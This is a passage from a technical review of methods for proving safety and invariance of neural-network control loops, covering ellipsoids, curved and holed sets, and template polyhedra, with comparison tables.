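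A function like this can describe a set with a hole, but such a set is difficult to find because the search imposes the condition on ḣ over the whole domain. Outside the set, where h is negative, the condition forces h to increase. But h cannot change at an equilibrium, so every equilibrium in the domain must lie inside the set. A continuous controller that makes the robot circle the block must have an equilibrium inside the block, even though the robot never gets there. That equilibrium is in the hole, so one would have to cut the block out of the domain before searching.

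| Example | State variables | Neurons in the fitted model | Cells at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path following | 2 | 15 | 162 | 26 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 35 | 2,922 | 157 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 15 | 45,896 | 4,178 s |

The times include a search for a function that decreases along every trajectory in the set, to show that all of them reach the equilibrium. Only the path-following example has a neural controller. In all three examples, the analysed network is a model fitted to the machine and controller together, and the proof includes no bound on the fitting error. The sets look larger than those from two earlier methods, but this may be partly because they were computed for a fitted model.

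The cart-pole example also did not need a non-convex set. The controller is linear with a limit of 60 on the command, and each state variable stays between −1 and 1. On that domain the command never exceeds 48.5, so the limit has no effect and the loop is linear. For a linear loop, the average of two trajectories is also a trajectory, so the largest invariant subset of a convex region is always convex. The 45,896 cells therefore result from this representation and are a poor measure of how complicated the loop is.

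### Ellipsoids

Ellipsoids are an older choice. They are convex, so they do no better than polyhedra in the corridor, but they suit lightly damped rotating loops, for which a template may need hundreds of directions. An ellipsoid is the set

(x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) ≤ 1,

where x* is the equilibrium and P is a symmetric matrix with n(n + 1)/2 independent entries.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, find P for a given neural controller by semidefinite programming, whereas FI-ODE learns the controller as well. They replace each neuron by a quadratic inequality. If v and y are the deviations of its input and output from their equilibrium values, then

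(y − αv)(βv − y) ≥ 0,

which means that the output lies between lines of slopes α and β. For tanh with an equilibrium input of zero, β is 1, and α depends on how far the input can move. It is 0.90 if the input stays within ±0.6 and 0.63 if it can reach ±1.4.

The program searches for a matrix P and non-negative weights on these inequalities that together prove (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) decreases at every step. It also constrains the ellipsoid to the region where the slopes are valid. The user must choose the input limits beforehand. Wide limits allow a larger ellipsoid but make the slopes looser, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

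They test a pendulum with two state variables and a car's lateral motion with four, each controlled by a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. They report no running times. For the car, adding constraints that relate a neuron's behaviour at one step to its behaviour at the next raised the determinant of the inverse matrix from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so it grew by a factor of about 1.9, not the 3.4 implied by their description of the determinant as proportional to the volume.

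The extra constraints complicate safety proofs by adding one memory variable per neuron, which puts the invariant ellipsoid in a larger space. The four-dimensional ellipsoid that Yin and colleagues report is the slice where the memory is zero. Trajectories that start in this slice converge, but they may leave it first. To prove safety, one has to show that the projection of the full ellipsoid contains no bad states, and this projection is at least as large as the slice.

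### Curved sets from learned coordinates

Song and colleagues also certify a given controller, but their learned coordinates allow curved sets. Such a set can be far from convex, but it is always a continuously deformed cube, so it cannot have a hole. In the corridor, it could wrap almost all the way around the block and leave a gap opposite the dock, since the robot always drives away from the gap. No such set works for the patrolling robot, because a set without a hole that contains a full lap around the block also contains the block.

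Their 45 test systems are 20 pendulum controllers and 20 cart-pole controllers with 128 neurons each, and five planar-aircraft controllers with 24 neurons each. Training uses random points, points found by attacks, and boundary points that gave poor results in earlier rounds. Each round uses up to about 12,000 points for the pendulum and cart-pole and 197,000 for the aircraft. The method was faster than the adapted baseline on all 40 pendulum and cart-pole systems. It was slower on the aircraft, where the baseline failed quickly.

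The volumes vary widely even for the same machine and network size, from 3.7 to 150 per cent of the requested volume for the cart-pole. The training objective penalises states that leave the cube and sets that are off-centre, but it does not reward volume. The tiny volumes of the aircraft sets may therefore be due as much to the objective as to the aircraft. Adding a reward for volume would be an easy way to test this.

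### What a fixed template still offers

The table compares what each kind of set can express with the largest tests of each method.

| Work | Set | Can it have a hole? | What the network represents | Most state variables tested | Most neurons tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jouret and colleagues | Polytope minus obstacles, given in advance | Yes | Controller | 8, without obstacles | 512 |
| *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* | Union of boxes | Yes | Machine | 2 | 768 |
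| Samanipour and Poonawala | Region where a piecewise affine function is non-negative | Yes, with a suitable domain | Machine and controller together | 4 | 35 |
| Yin and colleagues | Ellipsoid | No | Controller | 4 | 64 |
| Song and colleagues | Deformed cube | No | Controller | 6 | 128 |

A template polyhedron cannot have a hole either, but once its facet directions are fixed, it is described by m offsets however many steps the search takes. An octagon for four state variables has 32 offsets, whereas the cart-pole set found by Samanipour and Poonawala has 45,896 cells, each with its own affine function. A small onboard computer can check whether a state is in the octagon with 32 comparisons. An ellipsoid's description also stays the same size, since its matrix P has only ten independent entries for four variables.

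The certificate is just as simple. It consists of the m inequalities Φ_i(b) ≤ b_i, which anyone can recheck with a different solver. A failed inequality identifies the facet and often a state that escapes through it. In a union of boxes, each box depends on the others because its next states may land in any of them, so removing one box can invalidate many more. Unions of template polyhedra have the same problem, although four rectangles with 16 offsets in total would be enough to describe the corridor.

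Tightening can also stop at any step, because every polyhedron it produces is invariant. The growing sets of Samanipour and Poonawala share this property, but the recursion on boxes does not. It starts from a set that is usually not invariant, and invariance is guaranteed only once the set stops changing. For the loop x⁺ = 1.01x on [−1, 1], 100 rounds of the exact recursion leave the interval [−0.37, 0.37], which is still not invariant.
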